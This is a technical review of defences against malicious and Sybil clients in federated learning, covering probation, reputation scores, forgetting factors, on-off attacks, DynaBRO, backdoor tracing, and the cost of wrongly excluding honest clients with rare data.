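Although a federated learning server is central, it doesn't automatically detect when two accounts belong to the same person. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, only trusted certification could eliminate this problem completely. An authority would have to issue each participant exactly one identity, which in practice means checking applicants by hand or in person. That is feasible for a dozen hospitals but hardly for a million phones. Keys built into the hardware are a partial substitute, since the attacker then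 needs another device for each new identity.

Certification does little about compromised members, who keep their valid certificates until the authority discovers the theft and revokes them.

The server can also look for Sybils by comparing clients' updates. FoolsGold, another defence that Al Mallah and colleagues describe, looks for clients whose updates are unusually similar, and it doesn't require an estimate of the number of Sybils. It does little against a banned attacker who returns alone, because no other client's updates resemble the attacker's.

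### Probation and its cost

If attackers can easily get new identities and the server trusts newcomers, a ban achieves very little. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyses the same problem among strangers on the internet. In its model, members of a large population meet at random, decide whether to cooperate, and can change their identities. A lot of cooperation can survive if newcomers accept poor treatment from established players at first. Friedman and Resnick prove that if players occasionally make mistakes, no other equilibrium, or self-sustaining pattern of behaviour, achieves significantly more cooperation.

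Distrusting newcomers has a drawback that is hard to avoid while people can shed a bad reputation. *Cheap Pseudonyms*, a set of lecture slides on this work, lists two other options, charging for identifiers and having each person commit to a single one.

In federated learning, the server can impose the dues as a probation period. Suppose it screens a newcomer's first 20 updates but leaves them out of the average, admits the client if they pass, and needs five harmful updates to ban an attacker. Without probation, an attacker who returns after every ban can do harm each time it takes part. Probation makes each new identity send 20 acceptable updates before its five harmful ones can count, so at most a fifth of its updates do damage. The protection is weaker if one attacker can hold many identities at once, so probation works best when each identity takes money or effort to obtain.

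Honest newcomers also go through the 20-update probation. If the server draws ten of 100 clients per round, this takes about 200 rounds. A client that joins halfway through a 500-round training run will take part about 25 times, and the server will use only five of its updates. If every honest client joins as a newcomer and stays for 100 updates, the server will not use a fifth of the updates from honest clients.

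A milder rule gives newcomers a reduced weight. At a weight of 0.2, the 20 probation updates count as much as four normal ones, so an honest newcomer loses the equivalent of 16 updates instead of 20. The server also has to limit the size of each update, for example by clipping, because a low weight doesn't stop a very large update from dominating the average.

Reputation systems can put new clients on probation by giving them a low starting score, but this may also bring honest clients close to a ban. In Adaptive Federated Averaging, a prior of 2 and 2 gives a newcomer half the normal weight, and a prior of 1 and 4 lowers that to a fifth. The server blocks a client when the probability that its share of good updates is one half or less exceeds 0.95. With the 1 and 4 prior, that probability starts at 0.94, and a single bad verdict raises it to 0.97. One screening mistake in a client's first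 round would therefore permanently exclude it, even if it is honest. To avoid this, the server needs to set the starting weight separately from the blocking rule.

### Waiting before removing anyone

A detector may also need time before its decisions are reliable. Al Mallah and colleagues tested this with ten clients and a server that had a small validation dataset. In every round, the server measured the error of each client's model on this dataset and compared it with the client's error in the previous round. It removed clients whose error didn't improve over time. They argue that decisions in the first few rounds inevitably include many mistakes, so the server should only observe for a while.

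The defence started at round 0, 10 or 40. The malicious clients sent random numbers throughout training, only after a fixed number of honest rounds, or in rounds chosen at random. The table gives the model's accuracy on MNIST at round 58, calculated partly from reported differences.

| Malicious clients attack | No defence | Defence from round 0 | From round 10 | From round 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
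| Throughout | 75% | 72% | 82% | 78% |
| After some honest rounds | 89% | 96% | 97% | 90% |
| In random rounds | 15% | 22% | 36% | 22% |

Waiting ten rounds to start the defence helped in all three cases, but by only one percentage point against the late attackers. Against clients that attacked throughout, starting it immediately was worse than having no defence. Starting it at round 40 gave the attackers too much time.

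On CIFAR-10, waiting ten rounds added 13 points against constant attacks and eight against late ones, but made no difference against random ones. Waiting longer, until round 40, lost ten points against constant attacks but gained two against late attackers, who may not have done much harm by then.

These results support a short delay for this detector. They don't show that ten rounds is a good choice elsewhere, since the researchers tried only three starting points and gave every client a copy of the same training data. The researchers choose the delay by comparing precision and recall on a subset of clients, but a real server can't calculate either without knowing which clients are malicious.

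### SafeFL: 25 rounds of preparation

SafeFL has to wait before it can start detecting malicious clients because the server makes its artificial examples from the first 25 or 30 global models. On CIFAR-10, that is less than 2% of the 1,500 training rounds. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* reports that detection improved as the server collected up to about 25 models and changed little after that.

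During these rounds SafeFL clusters the models, normally with k-means, which divides them into a set number of groups. The choice of clustering method has a lasting effect. When the researchers used mean-shift instead for the preparation phase only, the share of clients classified correctly fell from 100% to 79% under one attack on accuracy and from 100% to 72% under a backdoor attack, hardly better than never flagging anyone.

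SafeFL looks well suited to handling attackers who first act after the preparation. The server tests every model on the same examples, so it can judge a newcomer's first update, and a compromised member's past good behavior doesn't count in its favor. Attackers who stay honest during the preparation would also leave the server with cleaner models to work from. But the main experiments don't test late attacks, because the malicious clients attacked in every round.

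The detection figures reported for a simpler version of SafeFL can't come from the rule as described. In this version, the server flags every client whose loss is above the median, which is about half of them. With 30% attackers, this rule can classify at most about 80% of clients correctly, but the paper reports 87% to 100%. Without attackers, it should wrongly flag about half of the clients, but the reported accuracy is at least 92%. This discrepancy is a reason to treat the paper's other detection figures with some caution.

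### Loss trends: one earlier round is enough

*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* requires much less history. The server compares the training loss $\ell_t$ that a client reports in round *t* with its previous report:

$$\Delta_t = \frac{|\ell_t - \ell_{t-1}|}{\ell_{t-1}}$$

(The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero.) The server flags a client if this change exceeds an upper threshold. It also flags a client if the change is below a lower threshold while the loss is still high, which may mean that the client isn't really training.

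Suppose a client's reported loss falls 10%, from 0.50 to 0.45. If it then rises 300%, to 1.80, the server reduces the client's weight for a fixed number of rounds. In a federation of five clients, a weight of 0.1 would lower the client's share of the average from 20% to 2.4%.

The experiment was a small test of a client that turns malicious. It had five clients with heterogeneous MNIST data and lasted 20 rounds. All five reported stable losses during a warm-up phase, and then one began to falsify its reports. The final accuracy was 84%, compared with 41% for plain averaging.

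That difference is hard to interpret. Plain averaging ignores reported losses, so false reports alone couldn't have reduced its accuracy to 41%. The malicious client presumably also sent harmful updates, but the paper describes only the false reports. If the client did send harmful updates, the test shows that the server can detect an attacker whose reported losses look suspicious, but provides little evidence about whether it can detect one whose reports look normal.

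A newcomer has no previous loss, so its first report can't trigger an alarm. Unless the server adds a probation period, every new identity gets at least one round at full weight. The paper leaves Sybil attacks to future work.

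## What happens when a client attacks only in some rounds?

An intermittent attacker mixes harmful rounds with honest ones. Researchers studied this behaviour in computer networks before federated learning existed. In an ad hoc network, devices pass on one another's messages without a central router, so each device must decide which neighbours to trust. Sun, Han and colleagues (2006), in *A trust evaluation framework in distributed networks*, proposed trust scores for making this decision and examined how attackers could manipulate them. In sensor networks, alternating between good and bad behaviour is called an on-off attack. According to *On-Off Attacks Mitigation against Trust Systems in Wireless Sensor Networks*, a captured sensor can stay trusted while behaving badly because it also behaves well at times.

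The usual remedies come from the same literature. *Investigating the Influence of Special On–Off Attacks on Challenge-Based Collaborative Intrusion Detection* describes two for intrusion detectors that rate one another. One is a forgetting factor, which gives recent behaviour more weight. The other is to make a high reputation take a long time to earn but only a few bad actions to lose. Fang, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Trusted Scheme for Defending On-Off Attack Based on BETA distribution*, look for trends and sudden differences in a score based on the Beta distribution, which Adaptive Federated Averaging also uses.

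### A long memory protects the attacker

Adaptive Federated Averaging blocks a client with no good verdicts after five bad ones, but a client with fifty good verdicts is blocked only after 69 bad ones, as the example of the compromised member showed. It never blocks a client that fails the screening every second round, because the client's good and bad verdicts stay balanced. The probability that its share of good updates is one half or less therefore stays near 0.5, below the 0.95 required for blocking.

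The server gives harmful updates that pass the screening about half the normal weight in the average, because it estimates that half of the client's updates are good.

With a forgetting factor, the server multiplies the old evidence by, say, 0.9 before it adds a new verdict. An unbroken run of good verdicts then adds up to at most 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If *n* bad rounds follow a long good record, the two totals are

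$$\text{good} = 10 \times 0.9^n, \qquad \text{bad} = 10\,(1 - 0.9^n)$$

The bad total overtakes the good one in the seventh bad round, when $0.9^n$ first falls below one half. If the server keeps the prior of 2 and 2 and the same blocking rule, it blocks the established client after about 15 bad verdicts instead of 69. A newcomer lasts six rounds instead of five.

However, forgetting also means that a client can erase a long bad record with seven good rounds, provided the server has not yet blocked it.

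The server also has to choose whether evidence fades every training round or only when the client takes part. If the server selects a client every tenth round and the evidence fades every round, only 35% of the old total is left each time the client returns. The total then never exceeds about 1.5 verdicts, so even a client that failed every time would stay below the blocking threshold. Letting evidence fade only when the client takes part avoids this problem.

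### Heavier penalties for bad rounds

The second remedy makes a bad round cost more than a good round earns. Suppose a score rises by *r* when a client passes the screening and falls by *p* when it fails. If the client fails in a share *x* of its rounds, the score neither rises nor falls in the long run when $xp = (1-x)r$, so the highest share of failures it can sustain is

$$x = \frac{r}{r+p}$$

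This fraction is one half if a failure lowers the score as much as a pass raises it, and one fifth if a failure lowers it four times as much. The table combines this fourfold penalty with the forgetting factor of 0.9.

| Scoring rule | Bad rounds that cancel a long good record | Good rounds that cancel a long bad record | Share of failed rounds the score tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forgetting, equal weights | As many as the good rounds | As many as the bad rounds | 50% |
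| Forgetting, equal weights | 7 | 7 | 50% |
| Forgetting, failures count four times | 3 | 16 | 20% |

The tolerated share of *harmful* rounds is usually higher, because screening misses some harmful updates. Let *q* be the probability that the server flags a harmful update and *f* the probability that it flags an honest one. A client that attacks in a share *h* of its rounds fails in a share $hq + (1-h)f$, so the score tolerates

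$$h = \frac{x - f}{q - f}$$

With *x* = 20% and *f* = 5%, a detector that catches 90% of harmful updates limits the client to attacking in 18% of its rounds. If the detector catches half of them, the limit is 33%. If it catches only 20%, the client can attack in every round without its score falling. A heavier penalty can make up for a mediocre detector, but it also lowers the false alarm rate an honest client can survive. If harmful updates are no more likely to be flagged than honest ones, no penalty can separate the two.

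### Trust as a hidden state

Instead of choosing fixed rules for the score, a server can learn when to raise or lower it. Palit (2025), in *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks*, treats each client's honesty as a hidden state that the server has to infer. In every round, the defence works as follows:

1. The server measures how well each client's model aligns with the global model, how far its size is from the median, and how it changes accuracy on a small validation dataset.
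2. It updates its belief that the client is malicious, using Bayes' rule.
3. A small neural network, the deep Q-network, decides whether to increase, reduce or hold the client's trust score. It learns by trial and error from a reward for accuracy and for penalising the right clients, with deductions for successful attacks and for reducing honest clients' trust.
4. The server weights the client's contribution by its trust score.

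Each round, the client's trust score is multiplied by $1 - 0.3A + 0.2C$, where *A* measures how anomalous the update is and *C* how much it contributes. If *A* is 1 and *C* is 0 in a harmful round, and *A* is 0 and *C* is 1 in an honest round, the factors are 0.7 and 1.2. Two honest rounds then offset one harmful round, because 0.7 × 1.2 × 1.2 is just over 1. The client can therefore attack in about 34% of rounds without its trust score falling over time.

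The belief formula has the same weakness as a long record of verdicts because it has no term for a client that switches between honest and malicious behavior. Suppose the server starts with even odds, and each good-looking round is twice as likely to come from an honest client as from a malicious one. After ten such rounds, the odds of honesty are 1,024 to 1, and it takes ten equally strong bad rounds to bring them back to even.

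A standard correction is to assume that an honest client has some probability, such as 5%, of turning malicious before each round. The estimated probability that the client is malicious then never settles below about 5%, however good its record, and three bad rounds raise it above one half. This has the same effect as a forgetting factor, but the designer has to state how often they expect clients to change.

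Palit tested the defence on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, drawing five per round for 50 rounds. The simulation used a vulnerability score to reassign the malicious clients each round, at a default ratio of 20%. Final accuracy was 61.5%, but the backdoor still worked on 41% of inputs with the trigger. In the baseline run, the attack success rate rose from 1% in the first round to 20% in the tenth and 43% in the last.

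The detection scores may explain this. Their AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random malicious client as more suspicious than a random honest one, was 0.53, and guessing would give 0.5. A controller can't make good decisions from a record that contains almost no information about who is malicious. The attack success rate was higher when the data was more heterogeneous, reaching 61% in the most heterogeneous setting.

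The experiments compare the deep Q-network with three other ways of controlling the trust scores, all of which ended at about 16% accuracy. The experiments don't include plain averaging or a robust rule, so it is unclear how much protection the defence added. The three alternatives may also have done poorly simply because the weights in the averaging formula don't have to add up to one, so reducing clients' trust can shrink the whole model.

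### DynaBRO: keeping the memory short

Worker momentum's guarantee counts every client that ever misbehaves as Byzantine. The guarantee no longer applies if more than half of the clients misbehave at some point, even if only a few do so in any one round.

Theorists model this situation as a set of Byzantine clients that changes between rounds. Karimireddy and colleagues showed that convergence is impossible if the set may change in every round. In *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024) later asked how many changes a method can withstand, and designed DynaBRO to withstand a limited number.

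Momentum, where each client sends a running average of its gradients, can fail when the malicious client changes between rounds. Consider three clients, only one of which is malicious at any time. A client that returns to honest behaviour still sends an average full of old harmful gradients. If another client turns malicious before that average has recovered, all three averages can end up biased in the same direction, each by at least 48% of the full bias, so their median is biased too. In a simulation with 3,000 rounds and a momentum of 0.99, changing the malicious client in 90 rounds was enough to keep the model away from the best solution.

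A method with a shorter memory recovers sooner but averages out less noise, which lets attackers hide a larger bias. For 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, the memory used in the theory is about 316 rounds for SafeguardSGD and 100 for momentum. SafeguardSGD's resets help only if clients change sides between its windows, and there is no reason to expect attackers to follow that schedule, as Dorfman and colleagues remark.

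#### An estimate from one round

DynaBRO gathers its evidence within a single round by having clients compute several gradients for the same model. One costly way to do this would be for every client to average about as many gradients as there are rounds. The honest averages would then be so close together that attackers could hide almost nothing among them. DynaBRO achieves nearly the same bias at a much lower cost with multilevel Monte Carlo estimation, a method that uses large samples rarely and small ones often:

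1. The server draws a random number *J*, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on.
2. Each client computes $2^J$ gradients on different random samples of its data.
3. The server applies a robust rule, such as the median, three times: to the clients' first gradients, to their averages over $2^{J-1}$ gradients, and to their averages over all $2^J$. The results are $\hat g^0$, $\hat g^{J-1}$ and $\hat g^J$.
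4. It combines them into the estimate that updates the model:

$$g = \hat g^0 + 2^J\left(\hat g^J - \hat g^{J-1}\right)$$

If $2^J$ is larger than the total number of rounds *T*, the server uses $\hat g^0$ alone.

Suppose the model has one parameter and the server draws *J* = 3, so each client computes eight gradients. If the robust rule gives 0.50 for the single gradients, 0.42 for the averages of four, and 0.40 for the averages of eight, the estimate is 0.50 + 8 × (0.40 − 0.42) = 0.34.

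The factor $2^J$ compensates for how rarely the server draws each value of *J*. If *J* could only be 1 or 2 and the server otherwise used $\hat g^0$, the expected estimate would be

$$\hat g^0 + \tfrac12 \cdot 2\,(\hat g^1 - \hat g^0) + \tfrac14 \cdot 4\,(\hat g^2 - \hat g^1) = \hat g^2$$

The intermediate terms cancel, leaving the result from the largest sample. With *T* rounds, that sample contains at least *T*/2 gradients per client. The expected number of gradient evaluations per round is still at most $1 + 1.5\log_2 T$, or about 21 for 10,000 rounds, but the estimate varies more from round to round.

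The estimate uses only gradients from the current round, so a client's earlier behaviour has no effect on it. Clients can switch between honest and malicious behaviour any number of times without weakening the guarantee, provided that only a minority is malicious in each round. This is consistent with the impossibility result, which concerns clients whose gradients have a fixed amount of noise in each round. DynaBRO lets clients reduce that noise before the next switch.

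#### The fail-safe filter

Switching between honest and malicious behavior is more dangerous *during* a round than between rounds. For example, data poisoning may corrupt only some of a client's samples, but one bad gradient can spoil the average of otherwise honest gradients. The server then multiplies the resulting error by $2^J$.

The filter therefore checks the difference between the two large-sample results before the server uses it:

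$$\lVert \hat g^J - \hat g^{J-1} \rVert \le \frac{c\,\mathcal V}{\sqrt{2^J}}$$

Here $\mathcal V$ is the largest possible distance between an honest gradient and the true one, and *c* stands for the constants and logarithms from the proof. If the difference exceeds the limit, the server uses $\hat g^0$ instead. The limit shrinks as the sample grows because honest averages become more precise. At *J* = 6, the multiplier is 64 and the limit is an eighth of $c\mathcal V$, so the correction is at most $8c\mathcal V$.

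With the filter, the squared size of the true gradient, averaged over *T* rounds, is at most of the order of

$$\mathcal V\sqrt{\frac{\gamma}{T}} + \mathcal V^2\gamma\,\frac{|\tau_d|}{T}$$

leaving out logarithms and constants of the training problem. The number γ depends on the robust rule and the share of attackers, and $|\tau_d|$ counts the rounds in which a client changes sides partway through. The second term stays in the background as long as that count grows no faster than about √*T*. This means roughly 100 such rounds in 10,000 or 1,000 in a million, so the tolerated share falls from 1% to 0.1%. Above that level, the error bound rises in proportion to the number of such rounds.

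Dorfman and colleagues also give a version that doesn't require the share of attackers as an input, though it still requires a value for $\mathcal V$ and tolerates fewer of these rounds. Its constants are set very conservatively. With 17 clients, 10,000 rounds and *J* = 6, the filter would accept differences of up to about 30 times $\mathcal V$.

#### Experiments with changing attackers

In the MNIST experiment, eight of 17 clients reversed the sign of their gradients, and the server used the trimmed mean. The simulation chose a new random set of eight attackers every *K* rounds. DynaBRO's accuracy was stable whether the set changed every five rounds or never.

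A momentum of 0.99, which averages over about 100 rounds, failed when the attackers changed every 100 rounds. A momentum of 0.9, which averages over about ten, still did well when they changed every 20 rounds. A method did little better than guessing when the attackers changed more often than the number of rounds it averaged over. The trend was similar in a second test, which used a different robust rule and an attack designed to hide in the noise, but there a momentum of 0.9 performed reasonably even with changes every five rounds.

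In the CIFAR-10 experiments, each of 25 clients could turn malicious at random in any round and stay malicious for a fixed time. Up to 18 clients could be malicious at once. The server combined client updates using the coordinate-wise median. The table gives the three settings.

| Chance of turning malicious per round | Duration | Average share of malicious clients | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
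| 1% | 10 rounds | About a tenth | Momentum of 0.9, slightly |
| 1% | 50 rounds | A third or more | DynaBRO, clearly |
| 5% | 10 rounds | A third or more | DynaBRO, clearly |

The results were similar with a cap of 12 malicious clients, so DynaBRO's advantage didn't depend on rounds with a malicious majority. All methods used the same total number of gradient computations.

These experiments ran without the fail-safe filter, and clients switched between honest and malicious behavior only between rounds. The results therefore support the short-memory estimator but don't test the part of the method to which the √*T* limit applies.

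The main obstacle to using DynaBRO in federated learning is its assumption that all clients draw their data from the same distribution. Averaging more gradients reduces the noise within a client's data but not the differences between clients. Two hospitals with different patients would still have different average gradients after a million gradients each, and attackers could pass off harmful updates as differences of this kind. Dorfman and colleagues say that applying their approach directly to heterogeneous data gives suboptimal bounds, and they leave a better extension to future work.

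### A backdoor planted in five rounds

DynaBRO protects the model's general accuracy, which an attacker can reduce only by attacking for many rounds or very strongly, but planting a backdoor may take much less. In *Never Too Late*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) trained a model on MNIST with 100 clients, ten per round. Three attackers took part honestly in all but five rounds, waiting three rounds after each attack. By the fourth attack round, the backdoor worked on 92% of inputs with the trigger, while ordinary accuracy remained stable.

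The harmful updates looked much like honest ones. When clients had similar data, the average cosine similarity between a client's model and the previous global model was 0.98 for honest clients and 0.95 for attackers. With heterogeneous data, the averages were 0.75 and 0.73. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.90 and 0.94), but three attackers in each of five rounds produced only 15 harmful updates, too few to rule out a small difference. FedCav, a defence that flags sudden rises in the loss clients report, raised no alarm in any attack round.

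The attackers' quiet rounds had a cost, because honest updates gradually weakened the backdoor. Attacks early in training also failed to establish one.

The experiment favored the attackers by placing all three in every attack round. If the server draws ten of 100 clients at random, three particular clients appear together in only about one round in 1,350. Someone who controls only three clients would therefore usually have to attack with one at a time, and Zeng and colleagues found that backdoors were weaker when each attacker appeared in fewer attack rounds.

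#### Tracing the attackers afterwards

Zeng and colleagues considered such attacks undetectable during training, so they developed a way to find the attackers later. The method starts when someone catches an input that activates the backdoor. It requires the server to have stored every global model and the list of participants for every round.

First, the server runs the captured input through all the stored models and compares each output with that of the final model, which has the backdoor. It then looks for sudden jumps in similarity, using three similarity measures and a majority vote of three anomaly detectors. Similarity alone doesn't identify the attack rounds, because later models inherit the backdoor from earlier ones.

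It then counts how many suspicious rounds each client took part in. It assumes that at least half of the attackers, but at most about 10% of the honest clients, are present in an attack round. An attacker is therefore about 25 times as likely as an honest client to be present in two given attack rounds.

A client with that record is still more likely to be honest than not, because attackers are rare. With three attackers among 100 clients, the odds that any one client is an attacker start at 3 to 97. Multiplying those odds by 25 gives a probability of about 44%. A third attack round raises it to about 79%.

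The table shows results on MNIST when all attackers used the same trigger. The first two rows are about attack rounds, and the last two are about attackers.

| What the server looks for | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Five attack rounds | 85% | 61% |
| Twelve attack rounds | 87% | 48% |
| Three attackers | 69% | 83% |
| Ten attackers | 53% | 48% |

Recall falls as the number of attack rounds grows because later attacks hardly change a model that already has the backdoor. Krum, used as a detector, identified the five attack rounds with 38% precision and 36% recall. But even with three attackers, nearly a third of the clients the tracing method flagged were honest, so its results are a poor basis for a permanent ban.

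Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the method also fails if attackers appear in the attack rounds no more often than honest clients do. It can therefore identify a small group of attackers who return repeatedly, but not a large group whose members each attack once.

### Is screening every round enough?

Memoryless screening has a clear advantage against intermittent attackers because behaving honestly in some rounds doesn't help them get harmful updates accepted in later ones. CustodianFL, for instance, kept accuracy high when the attackers were active in 40 randomly chosen rounds out of 100. But intermittent attacks make the number of harmful updates unpredictable, which is a problem for rules like Krum that need that number in advance, and for methods that always split clients into two groups.

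Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, designed a filter for this case. In their threat model, each malicious client decides independently in every round whether to attack. The server knows a few clients that are certainly honest and uses them as a reference:

1. It reduces each update to two numbers, its position along the two directions in which the updates vary most.
2. It sets a clustering radius from the distances between the known honest clients, so the radius adapts as training progresses.
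3. It groups updates that lie close together, identifies the honest group with the help of the reference clients, and sets isolated updates aside for a second look.
4. A small generator network adds artificial points around the edge of the honest group. The server clusters again, and isolated updates that these points connect to the group count as honest.

On CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, up to 60% of them malicious, accuracy was 80.4% to 81.5% under three attacks, compared with 82.0% for plain averaging without attackers. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean all ended below 18%.

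The reference clients account for much of that difference, since they free the server from relying on a majority. The test had only eight honest clients, and the method allows the server to know up to half of them. The server could have averaged those clients alone and been immune to every attack, but the comparison doesn't include this option. *Bant* (2025) instead relies on a small trial dataset, which has to resemble the clients' data. Its server scores clients by their effect on the loss over this dataset, and the set of honest clients may change at every step as long as it contains at least one.

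Neither kind of reference helps if a harmful update looks normal by the measure the server uses. The server can still detect a small, steady bias by adding up each client's updates over many rounds. In the earlier example, an attacker whose gradients were always 0.3 standard deviations too low stood out by three standard deviations after 100 rounds. If it attacks in only a share *h* of rounds, its sum drifts more slowly and takes $100/h^2$ rounds to reach the same distance. That is 400 rounds if it attacks in half of them and 10,000 if it attacks in a tenth. The attacker goes undetected for longer, but its average push on the model also falls to a half or a tenth.

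This calculation doesn't work for backdoors, because five rounds can be enough to plant one, before the server has a long record of the client. The server needs a better measurement within each round. The updates that Zeng and colleagues found indistinguishable were similar in direction and distance, but testing how the model behaves may still separate them, as the unlearning-based detector does. This detector keeps no record of earlier rounds, so an attacker's quiet rounds would not affect it, but a backdoor built up in weaker steps could still fall below its threshold.

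## What happens when an honest client is mistaken for an attacker?

The cost of a false positive depends on how long the verdict lasts. Suppose a screen wrongly flags an honest client in a share *f* of its rounds, independently, and the server bans a client at its *k*th flag. The probability that the client is banned within *n* rounds is

$$P = 1 - \sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\binom{n}{i} f^i (1-f)^{n-i}$$

With *f* = 1% and *n* = 100, this gives the 63% mentioned earlier for a ban at the first flag, but only about 8% for a ban at the third.

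This calculation is too optimistic because it treats the errors as independent. A client's data change little from round to round, so a screen that wrongly flags a client once will probably do so again. If three of 100 honest clients have rare data, and the screen flags those three in 30% of rounds and the others in 0.1%, its average false positive rate is still about 1%. A ban at the third flag removes hardly any of the other 97 clients, but removes each of the three after about ten rounds. The server bans fewer clients than it would if the errors were independent, but it loses all of the rare data.

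### Shut out without a ban

Per-round screening can have the same effect as a one-time exclusion if it rejects the same client every round. Suppose six honest clients have pictures of cats and send +1, while four honest clients have pictures of dogs and send −1. The average of their updates is +0.2, but the median is +1. Krum, set to withstand three attackers, also returns +1, because each cat client's update matches five others and each dog client's matches only three.

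Bao and He (2022), in *BOBA*, call this selection bias and point out that it can occur without an attacker. In the extreme case where each group has data from only one class, the model learns only the larger group's class and assigns it to every input.

*FedSV* reports experiments with 20 clients, each holding examples of only three of the ten handwritten digits. Multi-Krum, configured for 50% of clients being malicious, did worse when 20% were malicious than when 40% were. In the 20% case, the attackers happened to hold half of the examples of the digits 0, 1 and 2. The honest clients with the other half sent models far from everyone else's, so Multi-Krum never selected them and the global model got no examples of those digits.

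There is a limit to how well any screen can protect a small group. Bao and He show that, when clients hold different classes, the honest clients who hold each class must outnumber the attackers, so an honest majority overall isn't enough. If four clients hold all the examples of a class and the server has to withstand five colluding attackers, the attackers can form a larger, equally consistent group and take the honest group's place.

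Above that limit, a server can do better than measure the distance to the majority. In BOBA, Bao and He assume that clients differ only in their mix of classes, so an honest client's expected gradient is a weighted average of the gradients for the individual classes. With three classes, all honest gradients lie near a triangle, and a client that holds a single class sits near a corner. The server first finds the plane of the triangle, ignoring the gradients furthest from it. It then uses a few labelled examples of its own to locate the corners, which lets it estimate each client's mix. The server keeps a client with 100% of a rare class, which is unusual but possible, and drops a client whose estimated mix includes −40% of some class, since no honest client could have that mix.

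The assumption is restrictive, though. A hospital whose scanner produces different images of the same diseases doesn't fit the triangle, while the server keeps attackers who fit it by imitating an honest client.

### What the model loses

*A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) reports a finding by Touat and colleagues that classical robust methods may filter out honest clients with statistically rare data, which particularly affects minority groups. The excluded clients may then receive a model that works poorly on their data. They can also lose money if the federation pays for contributions. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) warns that badly designed incentives punish honest clients who don't conform.

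Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect this harm. If a class makes up 2% of the test data and the model never learns it, overall accuracy falls by at most two percentage points. Balanced accuracy is a better measure, and it fell when FedGT removed honest clients with extreme data.

Excluding an honest client doesn't always hurt the model. Tsai, Yen and Chen (2026), in *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning*, note that leaving out clients with skewed or noisy data may improve training, but heavily biased selection may make it worse. The server has to distinguish rare data from bad data, and high loss doesn't separate them. According to *FedPCA* (2025), clients with rare data and clients with wrong labels both have a higher loss than ordinary clients. Methods designed for fairness give high-loss clients more weight, which also increases the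 influence of mislabelled data. Adding a robust method reduces the weight of both groups.

### Readmitting clients that narrowly failed

FedDLAD, a defence against backdoors by Ding, Yang and Huang (2025), in *FedDLAD*, gives rejected updates a second hearing within the same round:

1. The server compares the directions of the clients' models and divides the clients into a trusted and an untrusted group.
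2. For each parameter, it finds the normal range of values across all updates, based on their quartiles. It reverses the sign of any value outside that range.
3. It averages the trusted group's updates into a reference.
4. It computes the cosine similarity between each untrusted update and the reference. Of the updates with a positive similarity, it pardons the *n* most similar.
5. It combines the reference with an average of the pardoned updates. The weights are the number of trusted clients and the number of pardoned ones.

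With 18 trusted clients and three pardons, for example, the pardoned updates supply one seventh of the result.

The tests had 50 clients, 10 of them malicious, and the server sampled 25 clients per round. The table shows what the pardon added when clients had heterogeneous data.

| Dataset | Accuracy without pardon | Accuracy with pardon | Attack success without pardon | Attack success with pardon |
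|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 86.7% | 87.7% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 89.3% | 90.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 74.4% | 76.2% | 8.2% | 4.7% |

Accuracy rose by 1.3 points on average, and the attack success rate fell on two datasets and rose on one. These differences are small compared with the variation between experiments. In the paper's main comparison, the complete system reached only 74.6% and 75.1% on CIFAR-10 at two levels of heterogeneity.

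The pardon also favours ordinary honest clients who narrowly failed the first test over those with rare data, because it goes to updates that resemble the trusted average. A client with rare data may send an update at right angles to the reference, or one that points slightly away from it, and the server won't pardon that however often it arrives. Step 2 can do further harm, because the values that encode a rare class may lie outside the normal range, in which case the server pushes the model away from what the client learned. Ding and colleagues don't report accuracy by class, so their results don't show how often this happens.

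If most of an attacker's update agrees with the reference and the harmful part is small, the server would pardon the attacker ahead of a client with rare data. The cap of *n* pardons limits how many attackers can return this way in one round.

### Less weight instead of exclusion

FLARE, the system by Younesi and colleagues, keeps doubtful clients in the average at a reduced weight. Each client has a reputation score between 0 and 1, which starts at 0.5. The server checks whether the client's update points the same way as its earlier ones, how far it lies from the other clients' updates, and how regularly the client takes part and responds. A good round adds 0.05 to the score and a suspicious one subtracts 0.15.

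The basic threshold is 0.5. A client scoring at or above it has full weight, and a client scoring below 0.25 is excluded. In between, the client's weight is its score divided by the threshold. A new client's score falls to 0.35 after one suspicious round, so it keeps 70% of its weight. A second suspicious round lowers the score to 0.20, which excludes the client. An established client with a score of 1 is excluded after six suspicious rounds in a row.

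The tests used 100 clients, with ten participating in each of 200 rounds. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the malicious clients sent random noise.

| Share of malicious clients | With soft exclusion | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92.2% | 83.5% |
| 10% | 90.6% | 82.4% |
| 20% | 88.6% | 79.9% |
| 30% | 85.1% | 76.7% |

Younesi and colleagues removed nine components in turn, and removing soft exclusion made the largest difference. It lowered accuracy by more than eight points in every row, even when only 5% of clients were attackers, which suggests that soft exclusion helps mainly by keeping honest updates in the average. These results call for caution because removing the noise that protects clients' privacy also lowered accuracy, by about two points in the same tests, although such noise normally reduces accuracy.

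A client's score rises by 0.05 after a normal round and falls by 0.15 after a suspicious one, so it declines over time if more than a quarter of the client's rounds are flagged. An honest client flagged in 30% of its rounds loses 0.01 per round on average and drifts towards exclusion. The adaptive attackers in the experiments attacked in 30% of rounds, so if the server caught every attack, they would have the same record as that honest client. A phone with a bad connection also loses points for irregular participation, even if its updates are perfect.

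Younesi and colleagues want temporarily unreliable clients to be able to recover, but their experiments selected participants only from clients that met the reputation threshold. In the published algorithm, if a client is below the exclusion line, its reputation score also drops by 0.15 every round. A client that isn't selected can't send good updates to restore its reputation, so exclusion is effectively permanent unless the server reserves some places for excluded clients.

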